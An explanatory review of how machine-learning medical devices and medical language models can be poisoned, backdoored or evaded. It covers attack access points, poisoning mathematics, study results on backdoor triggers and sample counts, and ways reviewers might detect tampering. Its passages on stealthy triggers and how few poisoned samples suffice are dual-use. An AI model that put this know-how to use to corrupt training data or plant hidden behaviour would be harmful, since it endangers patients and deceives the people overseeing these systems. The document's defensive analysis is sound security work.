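# Attacks on machine-learning medical devices through training data, retraining and hidden model behaviour

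## How a diagnostic model is made and where it can be tampered with

A machine-learning medical device uses a model fitted to data for a medical purpose, such as reading X-rays. The manufacturer collects scans with known findings, and a training program adjusts the model until its output agrees with those findings. Nobody writes the rules by which the model tells a collapsed lung from a healthy one. The device's behaviour therefore depends on the scans, the people who supplied and labelled them, and the training software. Someone who can influence any of these may be able to make the device err, and can do the tampering months before a hospital installs the device.

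Such devices are common in radiology. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through its 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On 16 January 2026, for example, the FDA cleared qXR-Detect, from the Mumbai company Qure.ai. It marks suspicious regions on adult chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories, for emergency physicians, family doctors and radiologists to consult while they read the image themselves. Qure.ai trained the model on about 2.5 million scans from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil, according to Innolitics' *qXR-Detect*, a regulatory consultancy's copy of the clearance file.

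### From the scanner to the training set

A radiographer taking a chest X-ray positions the patient and so decides what is in the frame, including any object the patient is wearing. The machine saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, and sends it to the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). More people and machines can write data at this stage, including hospital IT staff, the archive's supplier, any equipment on the same network and any intruder who gets in. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of healthcare AI security from Washington University in St. Louis, observe that criminals usually have no direct control over a model or its training data, but can poison the data by exploiting known weaknesses in these archives and in the outdated operating systems that many hospitals still run.

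Before the scan can be used for training, the hospital removes the patient's identifying details and exports a copy from its archive, sometimes to a data company that pools scans from many sites and sells them. Every copy is another place where someone can add, swap or alter files, and the manufacturer sees only the files it receives.

The next step is labelling the images. Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax, which FDA cleared in 2022, moves suspected cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) up the radiologist's queue. In the FDA summary, the manufacturer reports a training set of more than 1.5 million images, with labels from at least three qualified radiologists. Using several readers makes it harder for one careless or dishonest reader to change the final label, provided that the manufacturer has a sound way of settling disagreements, but it doesn't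 protect against someone who edits the label file afterwards.

The wording of radiology reports can also affect which scans go into a model's test set. Annalise found its test cases of tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous form of the condition, by running language-processing software over the original radiology reports.

### Training and weights

To a computer an X-ray is a grid of numbers. The model combines those numbers with a very large set of its own, the weights, and produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely a finding is. Training sets the weights. If *x* is a scan, *y* its label (1 for finding present, 0 for absent) and *f(x, w)* the score that the model gives with weights *w*, the training program looks for weights that make the average error over all *n* scans small:

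minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) × the sum, over all scans, of loss(*f(x, w)*, *y*)

The loss measures how far the score is from the label. The program starts from arbitrary weights or from those of a pretrained model, which somebody has already trained on broad data. It takes a small batch of scans, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The hospital receives the resulting weights but not the scans.

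An attacker doesn't need to see the weights, because changing the scans or labels changes the quantity in the formula that the program minimises to set them. One scan in 2.5 million contributes almost nothing to the average, but even in a training set this large, a group of altered scans that share an unusual feature can still shift the weights, because few unaltered scans have that feature and could counteract the change.

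At this stage, an attacker can also tamper with the model more directly. The engineers who run the training can change the weights, and so can a cloud company that trains the model for the manufacturer. The supplier of a pretrained model has already set some of the weights. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) also lists control of the source code, for instance through the third-party libraries, often open source, that training programs rely on. In federated learning, where hospitals keep their data and share only model updates, every participating hospital can influence the weights.

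### Validation, test sets and what the accuracy figures measure

Developers hold some scans back from training, as a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set repeatedly during development to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. At the end, they use the test set to estimate how well the finished model will perform on new patients. (Device regulators use "validation" differently, to mean showing that a finished product meets its users' needs.) A manufacturer that expects to release several versions can also keep a reference test set, a fixed collection of verified cases on which it tests each version.

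The two most important figures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the device flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. The model produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Raising the threshold tends to increase specificity but reduce sensitivity. Annalise tested its device at three thresholds on 949 cases, 413 with pneumothorax and 536 without. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the published percentages.

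| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed, of 413 | False alarms, of 536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring sensitivity | 96.6% | 84.1% | 14 | 85 |
| Balanced (default) | 93.9% | 92.2% | 25 | 42 |
| Favouring specificity | 89.1% | 95.7% | 45 | 23 |

All three rows use the same weights. Someone who could change only the threshold could more than triple the missed cases by moving it from the first row's value to the last row's, so the threshold should have the same protection as the model.

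The same test shows roughly how much damage an accuracy figure can hide. The 95% confidence interval for the default sensitivity runs from 91.8% to 96.1%. Suppose tampering caused the model to miss eight more of the 413 patients. Sensitivity would fall to about 92.0%, still inside that interval. FDA's requirement for this class of device, more than 80% on both measures, is looser still. Passing it is evidence that a device works on the cases tested, but provides little evidence about whether anyone has tampered with it.

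Test data can also come from outside suppliers. For another chest X-ray product, DeepTek's CXR Analyzer, 2,000 of the 3,000 scans in the standalone test came from a public database of the US National Institutes of Health and 1,000 from a commercial data platform, according to the summary at Innolitics. Tampering with a test set can hide a model's errors, though it doesn't change the model itself. The risk is greatest when one supplier provides both the training and test data, because the same alteration could be in both, and the model's mistakes would then be scored as correct. Annalise took its test cases from four US hospital networks that had not given it data before, which guards against this problem, although the stated purpose was statistical independence.

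### Release, use and update

At release, the manufacturer packages the weights with the surrounding software and installs them on its own cloud server or on the hospital's machines. Anyone who can write to the release package or to that server can replace the weights. When a hospital uses qXR-Detect, its software sends a de-identified scan over an encrypted connection, fetches the result and forwards it to the archive. An intruder on the hospital's side could alter the scan on its way in or the result on its way out. Altering the result takes no knowledge of machine learning. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity.

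qXR-Detect has a locked algorithm, so its weights stay the same between releases, however many patients it is used on. It also has a predetermined change control plan, a description of future changes that the regulator reviews in advance. FDA told Qure.ai in its clearance letter that a change consistent with the plan needs no new premarket notification. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives general advice on such plans. Most AI devices still don't have one. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports references to such plans for 12 of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorised that quarter.

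An attacker who works through training data can affect a locked model only through what is in the training set when training begins. An update that involves retraining exposes all the earlier steps to tampering again, and a model that retrains continuously on the data it receives keeps them exposed.

The documented poisonings outside the laboratory all targeted systems that kept learning after release. NIST lists attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, several large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and the submission of near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-classification service, to make it misclassify that family. In each case the attackers prepared their material after the first release and counted on the system to learn from it. None of these systems was medical or locked, so the cases are weak evidence about a device like qXR-Detect. NIST also considers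 poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process.

### What access each attack needs

The main attacks differ in what the attacker needs access to and at what point in the device's life. The table follows NIST's classification but renames "testing data control", which NIST uses to mean control over the inputs to a model in use, not over the manufacturer's test set.

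| Attack | Access before release or at an update | Access while the device is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so that a finished model errs | None | Control of the input, plus knowledge of the model, the ability to query it, or a similar model to practise on |
| Data poisoning: adding, altering or relabelling training data | Some of the training scans, their labels, or both | None |
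| Clean-label poisoning: altered scans keep labels that look correct | Some of the training scans, but not their labels | None |
| Backdoor: hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on | Some of the training data, or the training code | A trigger in a later input |
| Direct change of weights | The model file, the training process, or a share in federated learning | None, unless the change plants a backdoor; an intruder may also replace the weights on the server |

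Access to a deployed model can mean being able to change its weights, read them, send it queries, or alter the scans it receives. An attacker who poisons the training data needs none of these. Influence over part of that data is enough to cause errors on ordinary scans that nobody has altered.

A backdoor also frees the attacker from the first three, but not entirely from the fourth, because the hidden behaviour stays dormant until an input contains the trigger. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. Controlling the later inputs may be easy. NIST cites work on a backdoor in a face-recognition system that was triggered by physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. An object on a patient's chest could similarly carry a trigger into an X-ray without the attacker breaking into any computer, though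 this is untested in these sources.

If a manufacturer gathers new training scans from hospitals that already use its device, a hospital's archive supplies both the scans for diagnosis and part of the next training set. A single intruder in that archive could plant altered training scans and, after the update, insert the trigger into scans sent for diagnosis.

In evasion, by contrast, the attacker targets only the device in use. This takes more effort at that stage, though perhaps less than one would hope. NIST reports that recent methods that rely only on a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and Chang and colleagues point out that clinicians query such models as part of their job.

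### How the research has developed

Poisoning began outside medicine. NIST dates the first known example to 2006, against a program that generated signatures of computer worms, and the first backdoor created by poisoning to 2017. Medical researchers first focused on evasion. In a March 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reported successful attacks on three highly accurate medical image classifiers. In one example, a model classified a photograph of a benign mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After they added a calculated pattern too faint for a person to see, the same model classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. They knew of no such attack in health care at the time, but argued that the American medical billing system already created a motive for one.

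One of their proposals was to compute a hash of each image (a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file does) at capture and compare it with the hash of the file that reaches the algorithm. This would expose an alteration made in the archive, and a manufacturer could apply the same check to training scans. It would miss false labels, and also physical triggers, which are already in the image when it is captured.

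Research has continued to emphasize evasion. Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles on the security and privacy of healthcare AI from the preceding ten years. They found that 43.8% of the studies concerned evasion, while 8.2% concerned attacks that make a model unavailable or useless. By medical field, 41.1% dealt with diagnosis from images and 2% with predicting disease risk. (The first three percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of articles out of 101, so their base must be some other count.) These shares of papers are weak evidence of which attacks are more dangerous. Evasion probably takes fewer resources to study, since it needs a finished model and some images, while a poisoning experiment requires training a model again for every variation.

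The reviewers found no poisoning studies for several applications, including automated clinical coding and the prediction of treatment effects, and they suspect that researchers could not get suitable training data. Healthcare datasets are mostly private and attacking working hospital systems raises ethical concerns, so researchers across the field have run most of their experiments on public data under laboratory conditions.

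## How manipulated training data changes a diagnosis, and what signs it leaves

In the training formula above, every scan counts alike. If an attacker gets *m* poisoned scans in among *n* clean ones, the quantity that the program minimises has two parts:

minimise over *w*: (1/(*n* + *m*)) × (the sum, over clean scans, of loss(*f(x, w)*, *y*) + the sum, over poisoned scans, of loss(*f(x′, w)*, *y′*))

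The attacker chooses the scans *x′* and labels *y′* so that weights that make the whole expression small also give wrong answers for certain patients.

The second sum can matter even when *m* is 250 and *n* is a million, because the slope of the loss moves the weights, and scans differ greatly in how much slope they contribute. With the loss that developers normally use for yes-or-no questions, a scan pushes on the model's raw score in proportion to *f(x, w)* − *y*, the gap between the current score and the label. A scan of a collapsed lung that scores 0.99 but is falsely labelled "healthy" has a gap of 0.99, so it pushes 99 times as hard as a correctly labelled healthy scan that scores 0.01. False labels on 250 scans of the same kind also all push in the same direction, while false labels scattered at random over all kinds of scan largely cancel out.

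Clean scans push back, but mainly those that resemble the poisoned ones. Suppose that *a* clean scans all show a disease and look so alike that the model must give them the same score *p*. The attacker adds *b* scans of the same appearance, labelled healthy. The loss over this group is −*a* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This result does not include the rest of the training set. The table applies the result to 250 false examples and invented numbers of genuine scans.

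| Genuine scans of the same appearance | Score after poisoning | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.99 | Flagged |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | Flagged |
| 200 | 0.44 | Missed |
| 0 | 0 | Missed |

The decision boundary separates scans that score above the threshold from scans that score below it. A few hundred consistent false examples can move it where genuine examples are sparse, such as around a rare form of a disease, but will hardly move it where genuine examples are plentiful. The bottom row shows the situation in a backdoor attack. If no clean scan contains the trigger, none counteracts the false label. The formula is only a guide, because real networks use the same weights for scans that look different, but it explains much of what the experiments found.

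### What the attacker changes, and for what purpose

In relabelling, the attacker changes the finding attached to an image, for example by editing the label file, but leaves the image itself unchanged. Other attackers add fabricated patient records or alter the content of real ones. If a label is false, someone who compares it with the image can in principle see that they don't match.

In clean-label poisoning, the label still matches the image. The attacker alters the pixels of healthy scans, for example, and leaves the correct label "healthy" in place. The alterations form a pattern too faint for a radiologist to notice, but the model still learns to associate it with health. The attacker chooses a pattern that also occurs in, or can be added to, the scan of someone who is ill, so the model may classify that scan as healthy.

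Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, used the term more loosely, for poisoned text that is grammatical and makes sense. Working mostly at the Mayo Clinic, they fine-tuned one version of BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, on 65,000 de-identified notes on breast-cancer patients. They then trained the models further on example answers that included a drug name of the attacker's choosing. In one case, mesna replaced Tylenol as the treatment for pain. An oncologist would spot the error at once, because mesna protects the bladder during chemotherapy and doesn't relieve pain. But the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones on automatic measures of fluency, coherence and similarity to a reference answer.

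How easily an attack is detected depends on its purpose as much as its method. An attacker who wants to discredit a device may try to make it less accurate for all patients, which ordinary accuracy tests will tend to show. Errors aimed at one disease or one group of patients are harder to detect. If a model misses every case in a group that accounts for 2% of diseased patients, overall sensitivity falls by at most two percentage points. That is about the same as the drop caused by the eight extra missed patients in the pneumothorax example above, which stayed inside the confidence interval.

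### Random errors and planted patterns compared

The formula also predicts the effect of randomly flipped labels. If a tenth of the labels in every group of similar scans are wrong, the score for a diseased group falls from 1 to 0.9, which is still above a threshold of 0.5, so the answer stays the same. The answers should become unreliable only when about half the labels are wrong.

Chang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. They trained six kinds of model to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die. They flipped between 1% and 50% of the training labels and repeated each trial five times. With 10% flipped, four of the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, a small neural network lost 2.3 and a decision tree lost 8.9. With 50% flipped, accuracy fell to between 11.5% and 48.2%. They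 also trained a model to outline organs on abdominal CT scans, flipping half of the marked area in some of the training scans. With 10% of the training set corrupted, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones (the Dice coefficient, where 1 is perfect) fell by only 0.03, to 0.88.

The intensive-care figures may make the models look more robust than they were. One model, a support vector machine, had an accuracy of 88.5% without poisoning and 11.5% with half the labels flipped. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model predicted survival for every patient in the first case and death for every patient in the second. The 88.5% would then be just the share of patients who survived. Chang and colleagues report accuracy for this test but not sensitivity, which would have shown whether the model was making the same prediction for every patient.

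Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label errors with a backdoor under the same conditions. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on two public image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), using 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they added a small white square to the corner of randomly chosen images and gave them all the same label. The table shows their results with 400 of the 8,000 training images (5%) poisoned.

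| Images and classifier | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after label flipping | Clean accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 96.7% |
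| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 71.5% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 99.2% |

When the poisoned share was raised to 20%, the largest effect of label flipping grew to about seven percentage points, for logistic regression on digits. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points to label flipping, yet the backdoor worked on it almost every time. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that tolerates labelling errors would also withstand a deliberate attack.

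These results are weak evidence of what would happen to a medical device. Neither dataset is medical, none of the classifiers is a deep network, and each result comes from one random seed. With 2,000 test images, a difference of half a percentage point is ten images. The conspicuous white square also makes the attack easy, since hardly any clean digits have anything in that corner.

Chang and colleagues tested a similar attack on medical data. They added a short wave pattern to heart recordings (ECGs) and labelled them as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They then trained a network that had won a public competition, using the competition's 8,528 recordings. With 5% of the training set poisoned and a pattern 2% as long as the recording, the attack success rate was 97.67%, and accuracy on unaltered recordings fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%. With 1% poisoned, the attack failed completely.

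In the intensive-care records, by contrast, 1% was enough for an attack success rate of 94.05% against logistic regression. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the attackers wanted the model to predict. Most of these patients survived, so if the target was survival, a model without any backdoor could also score high.

### False medical articles in a language model's training text

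Some medical products summarise records or answer clinicians' questions, and manufacturers may build them on large language models trained on text from the internet. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested whether false articles in that text could make a model give harmful medical information.

The researchers used The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often train models on. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US archive of biomedical papers, but a significant part comes from a copy of the open web. In the article's supplement, they class seven of The Pile's 22 sources as vulnerable, meaning that people could add false material without review by an expert or an institution. They class Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, though they concede that vandalism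 of a little-read article might survive.

The researchers used a commercial language model to write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens (words or parts of words) each, for less than $100 in total. They mixed the articles directly into the training text instead of publishing them on the web. This simulates a successful attack but doesn't show how hard it would be to get the articles into a real collection and past its filters.

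The smaller models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. The team trained one clean version and six poisoned ones, with 0.5% or 1% of the text replaced. The larger models had 4 billion weights and trained on 104.7 billion tokens, with much smaller shares of the text replaced. The team found a significant increase in harmful output with as little as 0.001% of the text poisoned, which is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,750 articles of average length.

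To judge harm, the researchers gave the models short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had them continue the text. People then read hundreds of these passages from clean and poisoned models and marked the harmful ones. The result shows that a very small share of false text can have a measurable effect, though a statistically significant increase can still be small. The researchers acknowledge that models that merely continue text differ from products trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't establish how often a finished product would mislead a clinician.

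The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which included 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams and 500 about research abstracts. Few exam questions are likely to touch the subjects an attacker chose. Models this small may also score so low on medical exams that they have little accuracy to lose, so larger models would better test whether the benchmarks can detect poisoning. For models of either size, a manufacturer's exam scores are not good evidence that its training data is clean.

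The team then tried three common remedies. They told the model to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract, or trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. The first two work best with models trained to follow instructions, so their failure here is weaker evidence about commercial products.

Alber and colleagues also proposed a check on a model's output. The check uses GPT-4, a commercial language model, to break a passage into short statements of the form "drug, may treat, disease". It then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships drawn from PubMed, and treats statements without a match as suspect. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 85.7%.

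In practice, the check would raise far more false alarms than these figures suggest. The supplement's accuracy figure of 78.1% implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check cleared only about 44% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if 10 of 1,000 passages were harmful, the check would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 560 others. With so many false alarms, a clinician would soon ignore it, but it could help someone investigating a suspect model.

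### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Alber and colleagues give the poisoned text as a share of the training data. Manufacturers might conclude that a larger training set is safer, because an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

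The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

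The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack did not weaken as the models grew, so the poisoned share of the training data was not decisive.

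In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The design of that experiment matters when applying its result elsewhere. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one clean example of a harmful request without the trigger, which the model had to refuse. They increased only the ordinary, harmless material a hundredfold. This enlarged the rest of the training set without adding anything that contained the trigger, so one would expect a constant number from the formula above.

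Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow set of backdoors in text models of up to 13 billion weights. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, extend the finding to medicine. They state that attackers need only 100 to 500 poisoned samples regardless of dataset size, and that attacking an image classifier takes about 200 to 400 whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million. Their article combines results from 41 earlier studies with hypothetical scenarios, without new experiments, and offers little support for the claim about images.

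Abtahi and colleagues cite BadNets, a 2019 paper on backdoors in image classifiers, for the image figures. For the explanation, they cite Souly and colleagues, who studied only text, and a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and others. According to Khan and Abusager, that benchmark demonstrates that the success of such attacks varies substantially with the training procedure, the type of model and the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a universal number. Attacks with 100 samples, the lower end of the range, failed when Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch. Abtahi and colleagues' evidence table also lists a dataset size of 1 million to 100 million tokens for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, whereas Souly and colleagues trained models of those sizes on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

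The proposed explanation is that a training program goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images give 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the program goes through the clean images just as often. Repetition can explain why an attack needs a constant number of poisoned images only if the clean images don't counteract the poisoned ones, which depends on the attack.

If the trigger is artificial and never occurs in clean scans, no clean scans contradict the poisoned ones, and Abtahi and colleagues may well be right that a few hundred images would suffice in a large set. In their opening example, however, an insider adds about 250 images to a set of a million, and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The clean data already include such patients. If a group accounted for 5% of the scans and 2% of its scans showed cancer (both invented figures),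 there would be 1,000 genuine cases against 250 false ones, and by the formula the score would fall only from 1 to 0.8. The attack could still succeed against a smaller group or a rarer cancer, or if the device used a high threshold, but the text experiments provide no evidence that this kind of attack would work in general.

The medical experiments can't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset, because they varied the share without varying the dataset's size. In the ECG test, 1% of 8,528 recordings is about 85 and 5% is about 426 (somewhat fewer if the researchers first set some recordings aside for testing). Failure at 85 and success at 426 would fit a fixed number of a few hundred and a fixed share between 1% and 5% equally well. A direct test would add the same 250 poisoned X-rays to training sets of 20,000, 200,000 and a million,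 once with an artificial trigger and once with false labels on ordinary patients.

How the attacker distributes the poisoned data may also matter. Chang and colleagues repeated the ECG attack in simulated federated learning with 100 participants. When a fifth of the participants each had 20% of their recordings poisoned, the attack success rate was 42.3%. When half of them each had 10% poisoned, it was only 17.0%, even though slightly more data was poisoned in total, assuming all participants held equal amounts. The results are noisy, with clean accuracy ranging from 60.3% to 71.1% across the poisoned runs, against 70.2% without poisoning. Souly and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in text, where the attack needed more poisoned examples when more of them were placed in each batch.

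A large training set does not prove safety. The diseases and patient groups with the fewest genuine examples deserve the closest checks from the manufacturer, however many scans the set contains in total.

### What a reviewer could see in the data

The share of poisoned scans affects how easily a reviewer can find them. In a set of one million scans, 250 poisoned scans make up 0.025%. If 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 scans and all 250 poisoned ones came from one hospital, they make up 1.25% of that hospital's data. A reviewer who draws 500 scans at random from the whole set has about a 12% chance of finding at least one poisoned scan. Drawing 500 from the affected hospital raises that chance to more than 99%, with about six poisoned scans expected in the sample. Checking each supplier's data separately therefore works much better than sampling the combined set, provided the manufacturer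 still knows who supplied each scan.

A reviewer may draw a poisoned scan and not recognise it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that expert radiologists disagree in about 3% to 5% of cases. On that estimate, the 500 scans would contain 15 to 25 honest disagreements along with the six false labels. A pattern could distinguish the six, for example if they all concern the same finding and all change "present" to "absent".

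| What the attacker did | What a reviewer might see | When there may be nothing to see |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled scans at random | Labels that contradict the image or the original report; lower accuracy if there are many | The false labels are no more common than honest mistakes |
| Relabelled one disease or group | Errors that share a finding, hospital, labeller or date | The attacker chose borderline cases |
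| Added records | Near-copies, or scans with no matching examination at the hospital | The records come from real, staged visits |
| Altered scans and gave them false labels | The same odd feature always appearing with the same label; a file that differs from the original | The feature is faint and nobody kept the original |
| Altered scans and kept correct labels | A file that differs from the original | Nobody kept the original or its hash |
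| Added false medical text | Claims that contradict reference works; no traceable source | The subject is obscure or experts disagree about it |

Careless attackers leave contradictions within a record. Chang and colleagues point out that a patient's sex and height shouldn't change during a stay in intensive care, so random noise added to every field would be easy to spot. To avoid this, they altered only measurements that naturally vary, such as blood pressure. Their poisoned ECGs also closely resembled normal ones.

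A reviewer who compares labels with images will find nothing wrong in a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct. The hash check that Finlayson and colleagues proposed would expose the altered images, but only if the hospital recorded a hash at the scanner. It would miss staged visits, in which patients coordinate to attend real appointments and give scripted histories, because every record would be authentic. Abtahi and colleagues describe such visits as a hypothetical scenario without precedent.

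Even reading every training document might not reveal an attack on a language model. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others (2025), who trained a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts without including either the prompts or the responses in its training text. Filtering the data for the unwanted behaviour would find nothing, so a reviewer would have to look for it in the finished model.

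## How hidden behaviour is built into a model, and what signs it leaves

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Let *T(x)* be the scan *x* with the trigger added, and *t* the answer that the attacker wants. A model has a perfect backdoor if

its answer to *x* is *y*, the correct finding, for every ordinary scan, and

its answer to *T(x)* is *t*, whatever the correct finding is.

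Real backdoors come close to this without reaching it, so researchers report one measure for each condition:

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs answered correctly / all ordinary inputs

attack success rate = triggered inputs that receive the answer *t* / all triggered inputs

Both can be near 100% because they are calculated on different inputs. A manufacturer's test set normally contains no triggers, so it measures only clean accuracy. If a share *q* of the test cases did contain the trigger, the measured accuracy would be

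(1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × accuracy on triggered cases

If one case in a thousand contained the trigger, a model that got all of those cases wrong would lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

A simple classifier shows how one set of weights can be accurate on clean scans and still contain a backdoor. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with a brightness of 0, in every clean scan. Its weight then has no effect on the scores of clean scans, and training on them doesn't change it. Training on poisoned scans in which the pixel is white can therefore make the weight large enough for that pixel to outweigh the rest of the image. This is how logistic regression could stay accurate on handwritten digits in Khan and Abusager's experiment while the backdoor almost always worked.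 Deep networks combine pixels in more complicated ways, but they too can learn to respond to something that never appears in clean data.

A high attack success rate means little if a clean model would usually answer *t* anyway, as with Chang and colleagues' intensive-care records. A fair test uses only inputs whose correct answer is not *t*, and also runs them through a clean model.

### Marks added to an image

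Most of the early backdoor experiments used everyday photographs or toy datasets. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) instead attacked a model that checks chest X-rays for several diseases. Changing a few pixels in some of the training images was enough to plant a working backdoor, and the attacker did not need to take part in the training itself.

Nwadike and colleagues also found that explanation software, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, can reveal such a trigger. If a diagnosis depends on a few pixels in a corner, the software highlights that corner instead of the lungs. This works only if someone checks an image that contains the trigger, and if the trigger is confined to one place.

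*FIBA* (2021) describes a trigger spread across the image, so explanation software would probably have no small spot to highlight. An image can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attack changes the amplitudes but not the phases. Since the phases carry most of the information about where edges and shapes lie, the anatomy looks the same.

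The attack worked on three kinds of medical imaging task, including tasks in which the model gives an answer for every pixel. It also resisted several defences available at the time. Inserting the trigger took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as with older methods, which would do little to deter an attacker. A greater obstacle is that someone has to run the patient's scan through software before the model receives it.

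### Missing measurements as a trigger

Missing values in health records can act as a trigger that doesn't look like an alteration. Intensive care staff often have no time to record everything, and the pattern of gaps carries information. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used these gaps as a trigger in models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital (*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*).

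The models use the first 48 hours of records from MIMIC-III, arranged in a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements (816 cells). On average, 57% of the cells are empty. Before training, software fills each empty cell with the last known value or a standard one. It also produces a second grid, called a mask, with a 1 where staff took a measurement and a 0 where the software filled a gap. Developers often give the model both grids because the mask improves its predictions.

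The trigger is one specific arrangement of ones and zeros. Joe and colleagues trained a network on real masks to generate an arrangement that looks natural, then applied it to some of the training records and reversed those records' labels. They tested four kinds of model and repeated each experiment ten times.

Poisoning 0.4% of the training records gave an attack success rate of 98% against the linear model, the simplest one. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which added noise to the measured values, needed to poison 3% of the records to do as well. The researchers attribute the difference to the noise varying from record to record, while the mask was always the same.

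Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 11.5% of the test patients died. Joe and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the deaths without many false alarms. The backdoor reduced this area by about 0.01 on average for ordinary records, but by as much as 0.45 for triggered records, to below the 0.115 expected from random guessing.

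The attack did leave one sign in ordinary testing. When the attackers poisoned 5% of the data to make deaths look like survivals, the model performed worse on clean records. Deaths made up 13.5% of the training set, so if the 5% refers to the whole set, the attackers had relabelled more than a third of them. Relabelling a rare outcome leaves the model fewer genuine examples to learn from, which attackers could avoid by adding fabricated records instead.

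In each experiment, every poisoned record also had the same mask. Joe and colleagues showed that a generated mask resembled real masks about as closely as real masks resembled one another, so a person reading a single record would probably notice nothing. But identical gaps across 816 cells in many different patients' records would be very hard to explain by chance, and a simple search for duplicate masks should find them. The published tests of stealth did not include such a search.

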